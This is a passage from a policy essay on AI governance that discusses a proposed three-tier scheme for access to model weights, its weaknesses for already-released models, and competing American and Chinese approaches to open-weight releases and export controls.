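In September 2026, Toh and Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation proposed replacing the choice between open and closed weights with three levels of access.

| Tier | Intended use | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning and teaching | Broad, and anonymous if users wish | Open |
| 2 | Research and development | Registration, identity checks and usage rules that tighten as capability rises | Open or restricted |
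| 3 | The most capable or consequential systems | Vetted organisations, with records of use | Not available for public download |

An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assess each system on four criteria: capability, autonomy, field of use, and intended purpose and safety. The system would go in the highest tier that any of the four indicated. A moderately capable model that can acquire resources by itself could therefore belong in Tier 3, and a developer couldn't get a powerful model into a lower tier by calling it educational.

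This would leave most small models open while keeping the ability to monitor and withdraw the most powerful ones. It would also suit the Hugging Face case if incident responders could get vetted access in advance, although sending credentials to a provider would still be a problem. But the criteria could be too broad. They put systems offered for "autonomous operation" in at least Tier 3, which might include a weak model that does a harmless task unattended. A system with removable safeguards may also move up a tier provisionally until its developer supplies better evidence, and few open-weight models could avoid that today.

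The boundary would also need regular revision. If Tier 3 covers models near the current frontier, today's restricted models could become downloadable in a year or two, once better ones exist, even though they are no less dangerous. If it covers models above a fixed level of danger, more and more new models will fall into it, until it includes most useful ones.

Tiered access is harder to apply to models that are already public. GLM-5.3 would probably belong in Tier 3 because of its hacking abilities, but classifying it now would not recover the copies already downloaded. A regulator could at most ask hubs and hosting companies to stop offering it. Tiered access would therefore mainly affect future models, and only those substantially more dangerous than what people already have.

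Other countries could undermine even that. If only American developers had to keep Tier 3 weights private, attackers could download an equivalent Chinese model as soon as one appeared. The leading open-weight models already come from China, so an American rule might delay attackers by only a few months, or not at all. The Manhattan Institute therefore proposes that American companies release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule once the models pass independent risk evaluations. In return, the companies would get legal protection from competition law when they cooperate on security. The plan would give customers an alternative to Chinese models, but it wouldn't stop attackers from choosing whichever model passed the weakest tests.

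Chinese policy may make international limits more realistic than they seemed in July. Ding and Anderson report that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and that "world-leading" language models could face restrictions on use abroad. Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with reduced offensive abilities. The export rules are only a draft, and they may serve China's strategic interests more than international safety. It is also unclear whether the companies filtered the training data or only trained the finished models to refuse. Later owners could reverse refusal training much more easily than data filtering.
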